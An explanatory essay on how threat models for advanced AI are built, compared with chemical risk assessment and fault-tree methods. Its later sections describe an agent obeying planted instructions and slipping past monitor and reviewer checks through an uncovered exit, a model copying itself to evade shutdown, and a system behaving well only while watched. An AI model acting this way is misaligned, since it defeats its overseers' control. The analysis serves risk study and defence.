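# How threat models for advanced AI are built, and whether its risks can be specified causally

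## What a threat model is and what makes it causal

A threat model for advanced AI describes how such a system could cause a particular harm. It specifies who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. The harms range from a forged video to human extinction. People who study threat models disagree about how much one must contain before it deserves belief. In the spring of 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University asked for an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world, and pointed to existing models of COVID and climate change.

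### Cowen's challenge and the first replies

The written version came in April, in Cowen's blog post *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*. Cowen had asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, for the leading refereed paper with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. GPT-4 offered a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which has no such calibration, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is a book, not a refereed article. (A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any person in almost every cognitive field.) Cowen took the answer to mean that no such paper existed, and the people he asked could not name one either.

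Some writers put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future, at 30, 80 or 99 per cent. Cowen thought anyone that confident should be able to model at least the basic mechanics. He added that the missing paper did not make the claims wrong.

In May, Cowen repeated the demand on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk, as he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). A forum thread, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, quotes the passage ("X-risk" is short for existential risk). Cowen said that with COVID or the climate, anyone can look at a model, decide whether they like it, and see it "tested against data", but that he had not found a single model for AGI after some twenty years of serious discussion.

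One commenter in the thread pointed to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's step-by-step argument about power-seeking AI, but doubted that Cowen would like it. Another strongly opposed using mathematics, because nobody knows which technical paths lead to AGI or what goals such a system would have, so a model would only give a false impression of knowledge. A third built a small simulation of misalignment, the mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In the simulation, alignment first improves, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. The builder reported that Cowen agreed it was cool, but not actual evidence.

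A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Tyler Cowen's challenge* raises a clever objection. Suppose that ten million years ago somebody had claimed that the descendants of chimpanzees might one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two species lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. The commenter does not know how anyone could have written down a model of this threat and tested it, and any account would have had to include speculation about weapons. The analogy shows that a lack of models is weak evidence of a lack of danger, but it doesn't help distinguish sound speculation from unsound speculation, which was Cowen's original difficulty.

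### Hazard, harm and the two halves of a threat model

In risk engineering, a hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a toxic gas or a capability of an AI system. Harm is the damage that results, and a causal pathway is the ordered series of steps from hazard to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) calls laying out those steps "scenario building" and assigning them a likelihood and a severity "risk estimation". It recommends doing both, because estimates alone leave out much of the risk but are needed to settle trade-offs.

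Touzet and colleagues reserve the term "threat modeling" for pathways with an adversary who intends harm, such as a terrorist group. Writers on AI alignment use it more broadly to include harm that nobody intends. Cowen's challenge concerns the broader sense.

Pathways also differ in how the harm starts (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, 2019). In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do wrong, for instance by faking a politician's voice. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. In structural harm, which can build up slowly, the technology changes the pressures on people until damage follows, even if it works as designed and nobody abuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the European railways of 1914. On one disputed reading, the interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing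 decisions to mobilise, which helped cause a war that many of them saw as defensive.

The most useful breakdown of a threat model for the most serious claims comes from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides that give his personal views, he splits a threat model into a development model of how people come to build AGI and a risk model of how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe. He also shows what goes wrong when either is missing.

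In the old picture, AGI is a utility maximiser, a system that always picks the action with the highest score on some fixed measure of value. This picture includes a risk model, because power, resources and staying in operation would help such a system score highly on almost any measure. But it doesn't explain how anyone would come to build the system, so nobody can say how likely it is. Another picture has AGI growing out of language models, or out of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. This development model is plausible, but it comes with no risk model. Without a description of the danger, there is no way to work out what would avert it.

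Shah's own candidate threat model has both parts. Developers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for example because a pandemic breaks out. The system adapts skilfully and keeps its large influence, but it no longer does what people want. Because the pathway has identifiable steps, remedies can target particular points in it. Developers could search during training for cases where the system generalises badly, or have it recognise unfamiliar conditions and fall back on a safe default. Shah concluded in his slides that the field did not yet have compelling examples of the two models.

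He also asks that both halves use the same notion of AGI, because definitions vary. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) published a probabilistic model of AI takeover, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. A comment under it, reporting on a workshop about the model, notes that some definitions of AGI would include a system that equals people only on tasks that take under a minute of thought. Such a system might have almost none of the long-range planning that a takeover needs. We can therefore infer little from a forecast of its arrival about when a system capable of takeover will arrive, and a threat model that switches between the two leaves that step unsupported. Joining the halves is hard even for careful authors. *Threat Model Literature Review*, for example, lists the lack of a development model as a weakness of Carlsmith's argument.

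### What "causal" adds

A common way to estimate the probability of a whole pathway is to multiply the probability of the first step by the conditional probability of each later step, given the steps before it. A causal model also specifies what would happen to later steps if someone changed an earlier one.

A smoke alarm shows the difference. Suppose a household keeps a record of 1,000 evenings. The alarm goes off on 20 of them, and on 5 of those 20 a fire damages the kitchen. No damage occurs when the alarm stays silent. Multiplying the 2 per cent chance of an alarm by the 25 per cent chance of damage given an alarm gives a 0.5 per cent chance of damage, or 5 evenings in 1,000. This is a good forecast for the next 1,000 evenings, provided the household goes on as before.

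Now somebody takes the battery out. If the chain were a guide to action, the first factor would fall to zero and the kitchen would be safe for ever. In fact pans burn as often as they did, nobody hears a warning, and the damage probably gets worse. The usual notation marks the distinction with the word "do":

- P(damage | no alarm) = 0, which describes the silent evenings in the record.
- P(damage | do(no alarm)) ≥ 0.005, which describes what follows when somebody silences the alarm.

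A causal model of the kitchen would have an arrow from the burning pan to the alarm and another from the pan to the damage. A third arrow would run from the alarm to the damage, because the noise alerts someone who can limit the damage. The model shows that a stove that switches itself off would help and that removing the alarm's battery would not, which the list of probabilities can't show, however accurate it is.

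So the chain is enough for someone betting on the outcome, but someone trying to prevent it needs the arrows. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a similar point about policy. Describing a risk as misuse directs attention to the malicious person, and describing it as an accident directs attention to the careless engineer. Both descriptions imply that changing that one agent's behaviour would make the harm much less likely, which is false on a structural account.

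Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better vision would have changed little, but a working brake could have saved the victim's life, and perhaps less pressure on the engineers could have too. People who agreed on every event in the crash could still disagree about where to intervene.

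### Four degrees of specification

Threat models differ in how much they commit their authors to. The four degrees of commitment below form a working scale, not an established one. The example is an epidemic, because Cowen chose it.

At its simplest, a threat model is a story, such as one in which a traveller brings a virus home, it spreads, and the hospitals overflow. Dougherty and Pfau use this minimal sense in *Threat Models (AI)*, where they define a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. A story can be true and can move people to act, but it doesn't give a reader who doubts it a specific claim to dispute.

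The second degree is an ordered list of steps. The traveller lands while infectious, infects some contacts before falling ill, and those contacts infect others faster than health officials can trace them. Each step can now fail separately, and someone can check whether it happens. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) asks AI developers for scenarios of this sort, in "discrete, measurable steps". The steps must follow the order in which the events would happen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) contrasts this causal or chronological logic with the argumentative logic of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The premises of such an argument can come in any order that persuades.

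The third degree is a network with probabilities. Each step becomes a node with a number or range attached, and arrows show which nodes depend on which. For example, whether hospitals fill up depends on the number of infections, but also on vaccination and the number of beds. Martin and his co-authors built a network of this kind by turning Carlsmith's steps into an influence diagram, which shows how uncertain quantities depend on one another. They gave the uncertain quantities probability distributions, so a reader can change the assumptions and see how the result changes. Such a network is causal only if its arrows stand for causes. If an arrow means only that two things tend to occur together, the network has the same problem as the smoke alarm.

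The fourth degree is a dynamic model tested against data. It has equations for how the situation changes over time, and measurements can prove it wrong. In the simplest epidemic model, *N* is the population, *S* the number of people who can still catch the disease and *I* the number now infectious. Each day, *γI* people recover and *βSI/N* are newly infected, where *β* measures how readily people infect one another. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so *S/N* is close to 1. With *β* at 0.4 and *γ* at 0.2, cases then grow by about 20 per cent a day. The prediction that closing the schools will halve *β*, and so stop the growth, is a causal claim with a number in it, and case counts will confirm or refute it within weeks.

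Even this benchmark relies partly on guesses. Another comment under *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* observes that COVID modelling combined equations for the infection with guesses about how the public would behave, and that many of the guesses were wrong. No one has equations for whether a government will decide to build nuclear weapons, either. The commenter concludes that a fair standard would ask for explicit models of the technical steps and expert judgement on the political ones.

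Writing a threat model in equations is not enough to reach the fourth degree either. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a blog post written in answer to Cowen, uses a textbook market in which consumers start with stocks of goods and trade them at prices that balance supply and demand. One consumer is a superintelligent AI, whose utility always rises with more of any good. Before trading begins, it chooses either *k* = 0, which means trading like everybody else, or *k* = 1, which means killing the others and taking their goods. The theorem that follows almost immediately is that an equilibrium with *k* = 1 always exists and no other equilibrium gives the AI higher utility.

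The post acknowledges that the result is close to cheating, since the AI is assumed to have the power to kill everyone. The model also leaves out production. One reader replied that an AI might end up with more if it kept people alive to make things for it, and asked for a version that included production. This is the kind of exchange Cowen said he wanted, about assumptions that everyone can see. But nobody has measured any of the quantities in the model, and no observation could count against it.

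A model of something that has never happened can still be tested against the past. One commenter in the LessWrong thread offered 300 dollars for a model of how much capability an AI system gains from each further investment in its own improvement. The commenter wanted to know which shapes of that curve lead to explosive growth, and whether the measured trends of deep learning come close to any of them. The commenter added that the model needs more work if it implies that a self-improving AI should have wiped everyone out in 1982.

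Cowen has set two different standards on this scale. In his April post he would accept "a formal model or calibration". A well-built network of the third degree might meet that standard, and so might the market with the murderous consumer if a journal published it. On the podcast he asked for models that have been tested against data, as COVID and climate models have, which is the fourth degree. His reported verdict on the homemade simulation, which had dynamics but no data, suggests that he meant the higher standard.

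## How the dangers of chemistry are specified

Cowen took his examples of well-modelled dangers from epidemics and the climate. Toxic chemicals are a clearer comparison, because planners use models of them to decide how close to a chemical plant people may live. The method, quantitative risk assessment, models how one substance at one site could escape from its tank and harm people, and calculates the expected number of deaths per year.

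### From a burst tank to deaths per year

Fertiliser plants store thousands of tonnes of ammonia. When it escapes, it forms a gas that burns the lungs. An analyst begins by listing the ways the ammonia could escape, such as a split tank or a truck that drives off while still connected. The analyst then takes each one through the same stages.

Analysts first estimate the failure frequency from records of similar equipment, or build it up from smaller faults with fault and event trees, which are branching diagrams of how failures combine. Next they calculate how fast the ammonia pours out, how much of it evaporates, and how the cloud spreads and thins as the wind carries it. This gives the concentration at any house downwind and how long it lasts.

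A dose-response function turns the concentration *C* and the exposure time *t* into a chance of death. The usual form is the probit function:

*Y* = *a* + *b* ln(*C*ⁿ*t*)

Toxicologists estimate the constants *a*, *b* and *n* for each substance, largely from animal experiments. *Y* is a score on a bell-curve scale, where 5 means a 50 per cent chance of death and 2.67 means a 1 per cent chance. If *n* is 2, doubling the concentration does as much harm as breathing the gas for four times as long.

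Suppose that a tank releases its ammonia once in 10,000 years, that the wind has a 0.2 chance of blowing toward some nearby homes, and that the cloud then has a 0.1 chance of killing any given person there. The yearly risk to that person is:

0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million

This is the individual risk, the chance that somebody who stays at one spot day and night will die in a given year because of the plant. A full assessment repeats the calculation for every kind of release and every kind of weather and adds up the results.

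Planners may also want the societal risk, which is how often an accident kills many people at once. If 500 people live in the homes, the expected toll is one death per 1,000 years, but the cloud would reach the homes once in 50,000 years and kill about 50 people at once.

The two measures can lead to opposite verdicts. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) gives the Dutch limits of the time. An existing plant could impose an individual risk of up to 10 in a million a year, and a new plant up to 1 in a million. Accidents that killed *N* or more people could happen at most 0.001/*N*² times a year, so accidents with ten times the deaths had to be a hundred times rarer. The imaginary tank passes the individual test at an existing plant and fails it at a new one. It fails the societal test at both, because 50 deaths are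 tolerable only once in 2.5 million years and the tank causes them fifty times as often.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) left more to judgement. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered sites with major accident hazards. The guidance divided risks into an intolerable band, a broadly acceptable band, and a middle band where operators had to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Operators in the middle band had to say what more they could do and why they hadn't done it. They could reject a measure because of its cost only if the cost was grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The guidance also warned inspectors that the inputs to its quick methods for societal risk could be very uncertain, and that they should treat the results as an indication of the level of risk.

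These assessments are still routine. Ammonia can be used to carry hydrogen, and Dutch ministers favour moving it inland by pipeline and barge. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, studied for the infrastructure ministry what could happen if an underground ammonia pipeline broke.

A chain of multiplied probabilities can be useless for deciding what to do, as the smoke alarm example showed. The ammonia chain can guide action because each number in it describes a physical mechanism that somebody can change. A second wall around the tank makes a release less likely, a valve that closes sooner shortens the exposure, and a planner can keep homes out of the area that is usually downwind. The model predicts how each change would affect the later steps.

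Researchers have also tested parts of the chain. Since the 1980s they have released ammonia in the open, measured the clouds and compared them with the predictions. Nobody can test the final figure, because confirming a frequency of once in 10,000 years would mean watching one plant for many times that long, or thousands of identical plants for decades. So even in chemistry, there is better evidence for the individual links than for the final figure calculated from them.

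### Seven teams and one ammonia store

ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001, showed how much the product can vary. Lauridsen and colleagues report that seven teams, including government bodies, research institutes and a university, assessed the same ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a jetty, a pipeline and a truck station. The plant was real, but the project altered the description of its surroundings to conceal its identity and invented a dense population nearby so that differences between the teams would show up.

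Six teams calculated probabilities. Some of their results lay very far apart:

| Result | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How often a truck's loading arm breaks or comes loose | once in 6.7 million years | once in 270 years |
| The same, after the teams agreed on common assumptions | once in 6.7 million years | once in 480 years |
| Distance at which the cloud from a burst pressurised tank could kill 1 per cent of people | 570 m | 3,800 m |
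| Average radius of the area with an individual risk above 10 in a million a year | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| People affected in an accident with a frequency of once in 100,000 years | 20 | 2,000 |

The estimates for the loading arm differed by a factor of about 25,000. Many of the disagreements over frequency had mundane causes. One team counted 10 metres of pipe in the pipeline that feeds the store, and another counted 1,000. Only some teams allowed for the hours when equipment stood idle. Teams even took different failure rates from the same data source.

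The project then had the teams recalculate with the same pipe length, hours of use and number of deliveries. For seven of the eleven events they all examined, the highest estimate was now at most 100 times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining gap as one to two orders of magnitude, with the truck's loading arm as the exception, but in their figures the estimates for a burst truck tank moved further apart, from a factor of about 150 to a factor of about 3,000.

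The teams disagreed about the loading arm because the most pessimistic team had analysed it in more detail than the data allowed. That team split the failure into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck moving off by accident, a defective flange and a badly made connection. Failure records existed only for the mechanical break, so the team had to guess the other three figures, and the guesses outweighed the one figure based on data. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. It's also possible that the other teams had left out real causes, and the comparison alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Splitting an event into finer causal steps helps only to the extent that something is known about those steps.

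The teams also disagreed about what terms meant. Some took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that its whole contents were suddenly in the air. Others assumed that the steel tank broke inside its concrete wall and that the wall held the liquid. One assumed a hole in part of the roof. For ammonia spilled from a ship onto water, the science itself was unsettled. The teams' estimates of the share that would evaporate ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. Their estimates of the distance at which the cloud could kill 1 per cent of people in unfavourable weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

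The six teams agreed much better on the order of the dangers. All six ranked the burst truck tank as the least likely of the common events. The seventh team counted barriers instead of calculating probabilities. It counted how many independent things had to go wrong for each event, but did not account for how strong each barrier was. It ranked the truck tank among the most likely events and the failure of the ship's loading arm among the least likely, although four of the other six teams had given the loading arm failure their highest frequency.

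ASSURANCE lowers the standard that one can fairly demand of AI threat models, because competent teams analysing a physical process that engineers had studied for decades still reached answers that differed by factors of thousands. Some standard remains, though, since the teams could compare their calculations line by line and discover that one of them had counted a hundred times as much pipe. Two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 and 50 per cent usually can't trace their disagreement to a particular step in a calculation.

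Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an older European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the teams' estimates differed by much more than the margins of error each team had stated. So a group's stated range is a poor guide to how far another group's estimate will be from its own.

### What the list of pathways left out

The ammonia teams all knew what they were looking for, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) show what can happen when nobody does. Engineers introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safe replacement for refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic. If an analyst had put a leaking CFC tank through the stages above, they would have correctly found that the chance of death in the neighbouring homes was close to zero.

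CFCs cause harm indirectly, by destroying ozone in the stratosphere. They hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up there, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it. Ozone shields the surface from the radiation that causes skin cancer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, more than forty years after CFCs were introduced. In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs.

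Better estimates of the leak rate or the lethal dose would not have revealed any of this. Lauridsen and colleagues call this sort of gap "completeness uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether a model covers everything that matters. In ASSURANCE, they could measure the effect of different input numbers but could describe incompleteness only in words.

A model of the right process can also leave out part of it. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, as the physicist Michael Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026). Of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, they counted on lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and thought lithium-7 would stay inert, but lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they had expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand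 people to serious radiation, and the number of deaths is still disputed.

An error of a factor of 2.5 is excellent by the standards of ASSURANCE. It did harm because people relied on the prediction when inhabited islands were within reach of the fallout. The accuracy a threat model needs therefore depends on the decision it informs. A ranking may be enough to choose which valve to replace first, but a decision to run a test that could harm thousands requires much greater accuracy.

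### A lethal agent is one link

Leaving out steps can also make a danger look far larger than it is. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult founded in 1987 whose leaders came to believe that they should bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. By the mid-1990s it had attracted more than 10,000 recruits, including trained scientists and engineers, and had programmes for chemical and biological weapons. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) quotes the historian Charles Townshend as saying that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. But the cult's several attacks with sarin and other agents killed dozens of people and injured thousands.

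Dozens of deaths is roughly one in 100,000 of the potential four million. The four million figure presumably comes from dividing a quantity of sarin by a lethal dose, which sets every later link in the chain to 1. It assumes that the whole stock reaches people, that each person receives exactly enough to die, and that nobody flees, gets treatment or stops the attackers. The equivalent in the ammonia calculation would be to count everyone the tank's contents could poison and ignore the wind.

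The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A system that can explain how a dangerous agent works has supplied at most one link in the causal chain, and how much this adds to the chance of mass death depends on the remaining links. Nielsen draws a more worrying lesson from Aum. Most groups that want to end the world are not very competent, and he fears that a superintelligence could give them the competence they lack. If he's right, these groups failed under conditions that no longer hold, and an estimate based on Aum would be misleading, just as ammonia records would be if somebody halved the thickness of every tank.

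### Two dangers examined in advance

People discovered the dangers of CFCs and Castle Bravo by encountering them, but physicists and biologists have examined at least two of the worst dangers in advance.

In 1946 the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and so end almost all life on Earth. Such a reaction can spread only if fusing nitrogen nuclei heat their surroundings faster than the hot gas loses heat. The physicists concluded, as Nielsen notes, that it would not spread, and later tests did not contradict them.

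Nothing of the kind had ever happened, so they had no failure frequency to work from. They didn't need one, because the catastrophe had a single mechanism and the laws governing it were fairly well understood. Unprecedented events can therefore sometimes be modelled.

Castle Bravo makes this less reassuring. Nielsen says he is glad that physicists were wrong about the lithium rather than the nitrogen. When a calculated risk is very small, most of the danger can come from the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the chance that a test will destroy the world at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake. If the true chance of disaster in the mistaken cases is one in 1,000, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the calculated risk.

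Mirror bacteria are a potential danger, though nobody has created them. Many of the molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same versions of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would be a copy of an existing bacterium with every molecule reversed. Some scientists believe that immune defences would fail to recognise it, so it could spread unchecked and cause a mass extinction. Nielsen describes how many of the researchers who had been pursuing elements of mirror life jointly explained the danger in *Science* and publicly abandoned the work.

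On the scale from the previous section, this is a threat model of the second degree. It has ordered steps: someone builds the organism, it escapes, immune systems miss it, and it multiplies. The steps rest on established biology, and other biologists can challenge each one. No one could estimate the number of deaths per year, as a Dutch planner would require, but the account persuaded people to give up their own research. By doing so, it may also have prevented the evidence that would have confirmed it, which is one of the "persuasion paradoxes" that Nielsen describes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023).

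### One compound or the whole of chemistry

Each of the successes so far concerns a particular thing with known properties, whether ammonia, nitrogen at a high temperature or a reversed bacterium. Now suppose somebody in 1800 had asked how dangerous chemistry would be.

Joseph Priestley collected ammonia gas in the 1770s, and a careful experimenter could then have measured how much of it kills an animal. But no one could have foreseen industrial synthesis, 15,000-tonne tanks or refrigerated ships, and no one had yet thought of nerve agents or CFCs. Someone forecasting honestly would have said that chemistry would produce new poisons and explosives along with much that was useful, that some of the harm would come from unexpected sources, and that nobody could say how much harm there would be. Cowen could have objected that this forecast had no model behind it, even though it would have been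 true.

Claims about AI fall on both sides of this comparison. A threat model in which a particular system helps a person with a particular attack is like a model of a compound, since testers can measure what the system does and compare it with what the person could do without it. AGI is closer to chemistry in 1800, because the term covers systems of any design, with any goals. A superintelligence would also produce further technologies, much as chemistry produced further compounds, and its dangers would include those of its inventions.

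Nielsen concentrates on this last possibility. He asks the reader to imagine asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe by which a bright teenager with 10,000 dollars and a month to spare could destroy the world. He calls this a "recipe for ruin". Whether one exists is a question about nature, and the answer does not depend on whether anyone ever builds a superintelligence. He then asks whether a superintelligence could find the recipe. Critics of AI risk often reject both claims together, that such a recipe exists and that a superintelligence could find it. Separating the claims lets critics say which one they doubt.

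The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a related idea, the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which Nielsen discusses in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and some people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom's main thought experiment is a history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. He regards it as luck that they actually required a vast industrial effort.

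One objection to recipes for ruin is that nature would already have produced them. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a form of ice called Ice-9 freezes any water it touches, and so freezes the oceans. If such a crystal were possible, the argument goes, molecules would have formed it by chance long ago. Nielsen accepts this as a reason not to expect Ice-9 to form by accident. But billions of years of random motion have produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules, and a designer who understands water would not search at random.

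He also describes a planet where people could be living with a recipe for ruin without knowing it. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium with a thin protective skin of oxide. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, and only their ignorance of chemistry protects them. Once they learn enough to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, one of them can light the sand. Burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so the fire sustains itself and spreads wherever there is sand.

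Both arguments show that our survival so far doesn't prove that no such recipe exists, but they don't show that one does. Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. Nielsen finds such recipes plausible, and reports that many imaginative scientists agree while other people can't conceive of the idea. That is evidence about intuitions, and experts' intuitions have been wrong in both directions. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

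Nielsen's argument has the same structure as the ammonia calculation. A person who expects to be safe from recipes for ruin must hope that at least one of four things is true: no such recipes exist, a superintelligence could not develop them, its safeguards would keep people from learning them, or nobody who learned them would be willing and able to use them. Ruin requires all four hopes to fail, and each failure could have a conditional probability. But there are no equipment records for estimating the first, the probability that such recipes exist. One person may put it at a half and another at one in a million, and they have no equipment to inspect that would settle the disagreement. The loading-arm teams' estimates differed almost as much, but everyone knew what sort of evidence would narrow the difference.

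Treating vulnerability as a matter of degree may help. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen suggests that in 1900 no power on Earth could have caused human extinction, that by 1960 the great powers plausibly could have at enormous expense, and that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly made smaller groups capable of world-changing destruction. These are rough judgements about quantities that people can study, such as how many groups could do a given amount of damage and what it would cost them. An analyst could track those costs without knowing whether an ultimate recipe exists.

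Chemistry also suggests a reply to Nielsen. People mostly dealt with its dangers one at a time, as they arose, with no general model of them. Nielsen grants that this approach has worked for thousands of innovations while preserving their benefits. He doubts that it would still work if a superintelligence made discoveries ten or a hundred times faster. At a hundred times the pace, a century's worth of new substances would arrive in a year, while governments would still negotiate each treaty at their usual speed. How much this matters depends on whether discovery can accelerate that much, since experiments also take time.

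The question might become easier with time. Nielsen compares the debate with climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström used different toy models and reached opposite conclusions about whether human activity could warm the Earth. Satisfactory models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus formed in the 1980s and 1990s. Arguments about superintelligence, he says, are still at the toy stage. The comparison makes the lack of a good model look less damning, but Arrhenius and Ångström were arguing about a physical quantity that researchers could measure.

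AI also differs from chemistry in a way that more measurement will not remove. A substance does not plan or adapt. If each of two independent safety valves fails once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000, because ammonia does nothing to make them fail at the same time. A burglar who faces two locks may wait for a night when both are open, or come in through the roof. An AI system that pursued a goal against its developers' wishes, and understood their safeguards, could likewise wait for the safeguards to fail together or find a way around them. Multiplying the failure rates would then understate the risk, perhaps enormously.

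This problem is partly familiar, since Aum could also plan and adapt, and security analysts routinely deal with such opponents. They cannot treat the chance of an attack as a fixed property of the site, because it changes with the defences. Lauridsen and colleagues could leave detailed human and managerial factors out of their comparison and still learn a good deal about tanks and clouds. But a threat model for an AI system that plans has to include how the system responds to each safeguard, so analysts can't estimate the probability of each stage separately and then multiply them. Developers have one advantage over chemical engineers, who can't stop ammonia from being poisonous, because they can retrain a system that behaves badly. But retraining is itself a safeguard, and a capable enough system might respond by learning to behave well only while somebody is checking.

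## Tracing a path from hazard to harm

Safety engineers use standard methods to trace the steps from a hazard to a harm, and researchers have begun to adapt them to AI. The main ones are fault trees, event trees, bow-tie diagrams and system-theoretic process analysis. They differ in where the analyst starts and what counts as a cause.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its systems. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out long tasks on its own. This one fixes software bugs that customers report, so it can read customers' messages, change the company's code and open the customer database. The harm to avoid is a leak of customer records.

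The company relies on three safeguards. The developer has trained the agent to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. A second AI model, the monitor, reads each command before it runs and blocks suspicious ones. A third model, the reviewer, checks the files the agent sends out.

### Backward from the harm, forward from the trigger

A fault tree starts from the harm, which engineers call the top event. Analysts ask what would have to happen immediately before it, and repeat the question for each answer until they reach events that somebody can estimate or prevent directly. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins alternatives.

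The records leave only if the agent tries to send them AND the attempt succeeds. The agent may try because an outsider planted an instruction in a customer's message AND the agent obeyed it, OR because the agent misread its task, OR because it is misaligned. The attempt succeeds if the monitor AND the reviewer miss it, OR if the agent uses an exit that neither covers, such as a public web page it has permission to edit.

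From the tree, analysts derive the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has six. The longest has four members: a planted instruction, an agent that obeys it, and a miss by each of the two checkers. The shortest have only two, such as a misread task and the uncovered exit. Touzet and colleagues recommend using cut sets to decide which failures to quantify and fix first. Analysts can see that closing the uncovered exit removes three of the six cut sets without knowing any probabilities.

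An event tree runs the other way, starting from one initiating event and moving forward in time. It divides in two wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Each path ends in an outcome, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along it. If outsiders plant 1,000 instructions in a year and each of the three safeguards fails 10 per cent of the time, the agent obeys 100 of the instructions, the monitor misses 10 of those attempts, and the reviewer misses 1. The last branch is whether a security officer notices the transfer and cuts the agent's access, which determines whether a few hundred records are lost or all of them.

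So a fault tree shows many routes to one harm but omits other harms that the same causes could produce. An event tree shows many outcomes of one trigger but omits other triggers, so the event tree for planted instructions doesn't cover an agent that misreads its task.

Event trees work best when the branches are definite events. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that begins with the release of a model able to devise very convincing phishing schemes. It branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether critical infrastructure is compromised. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure. But defences would detect the method at some companies and miss it at others, so the tree reduces thousands of separate results to a single yes or no.

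A bow tie combines the two trees around one unwanted event, drawn as the knot. Causes go on the left and consequences on the right. Analysts then mark preventive controls on the lines between the causes and the knot, and reactive controls on the lines between the knot and the consequences. For the company, one line on the right would lead to fraud against the customers, with forced password changes as a reactive control. The finished diagram shows at a glance which lines have no controls.

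Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, apply the method to a model that copies itself during or just after training. The model might have access to extra hardware or persuade people to provide it. To prevent this, developers could isolate the machines from outside networks or require several people to authorise access. If the model copied itself anyway, the copies might evade the off switch, and nobody could be sure they had found them all. Reactive controls include copy-detection software and, again, access controls.

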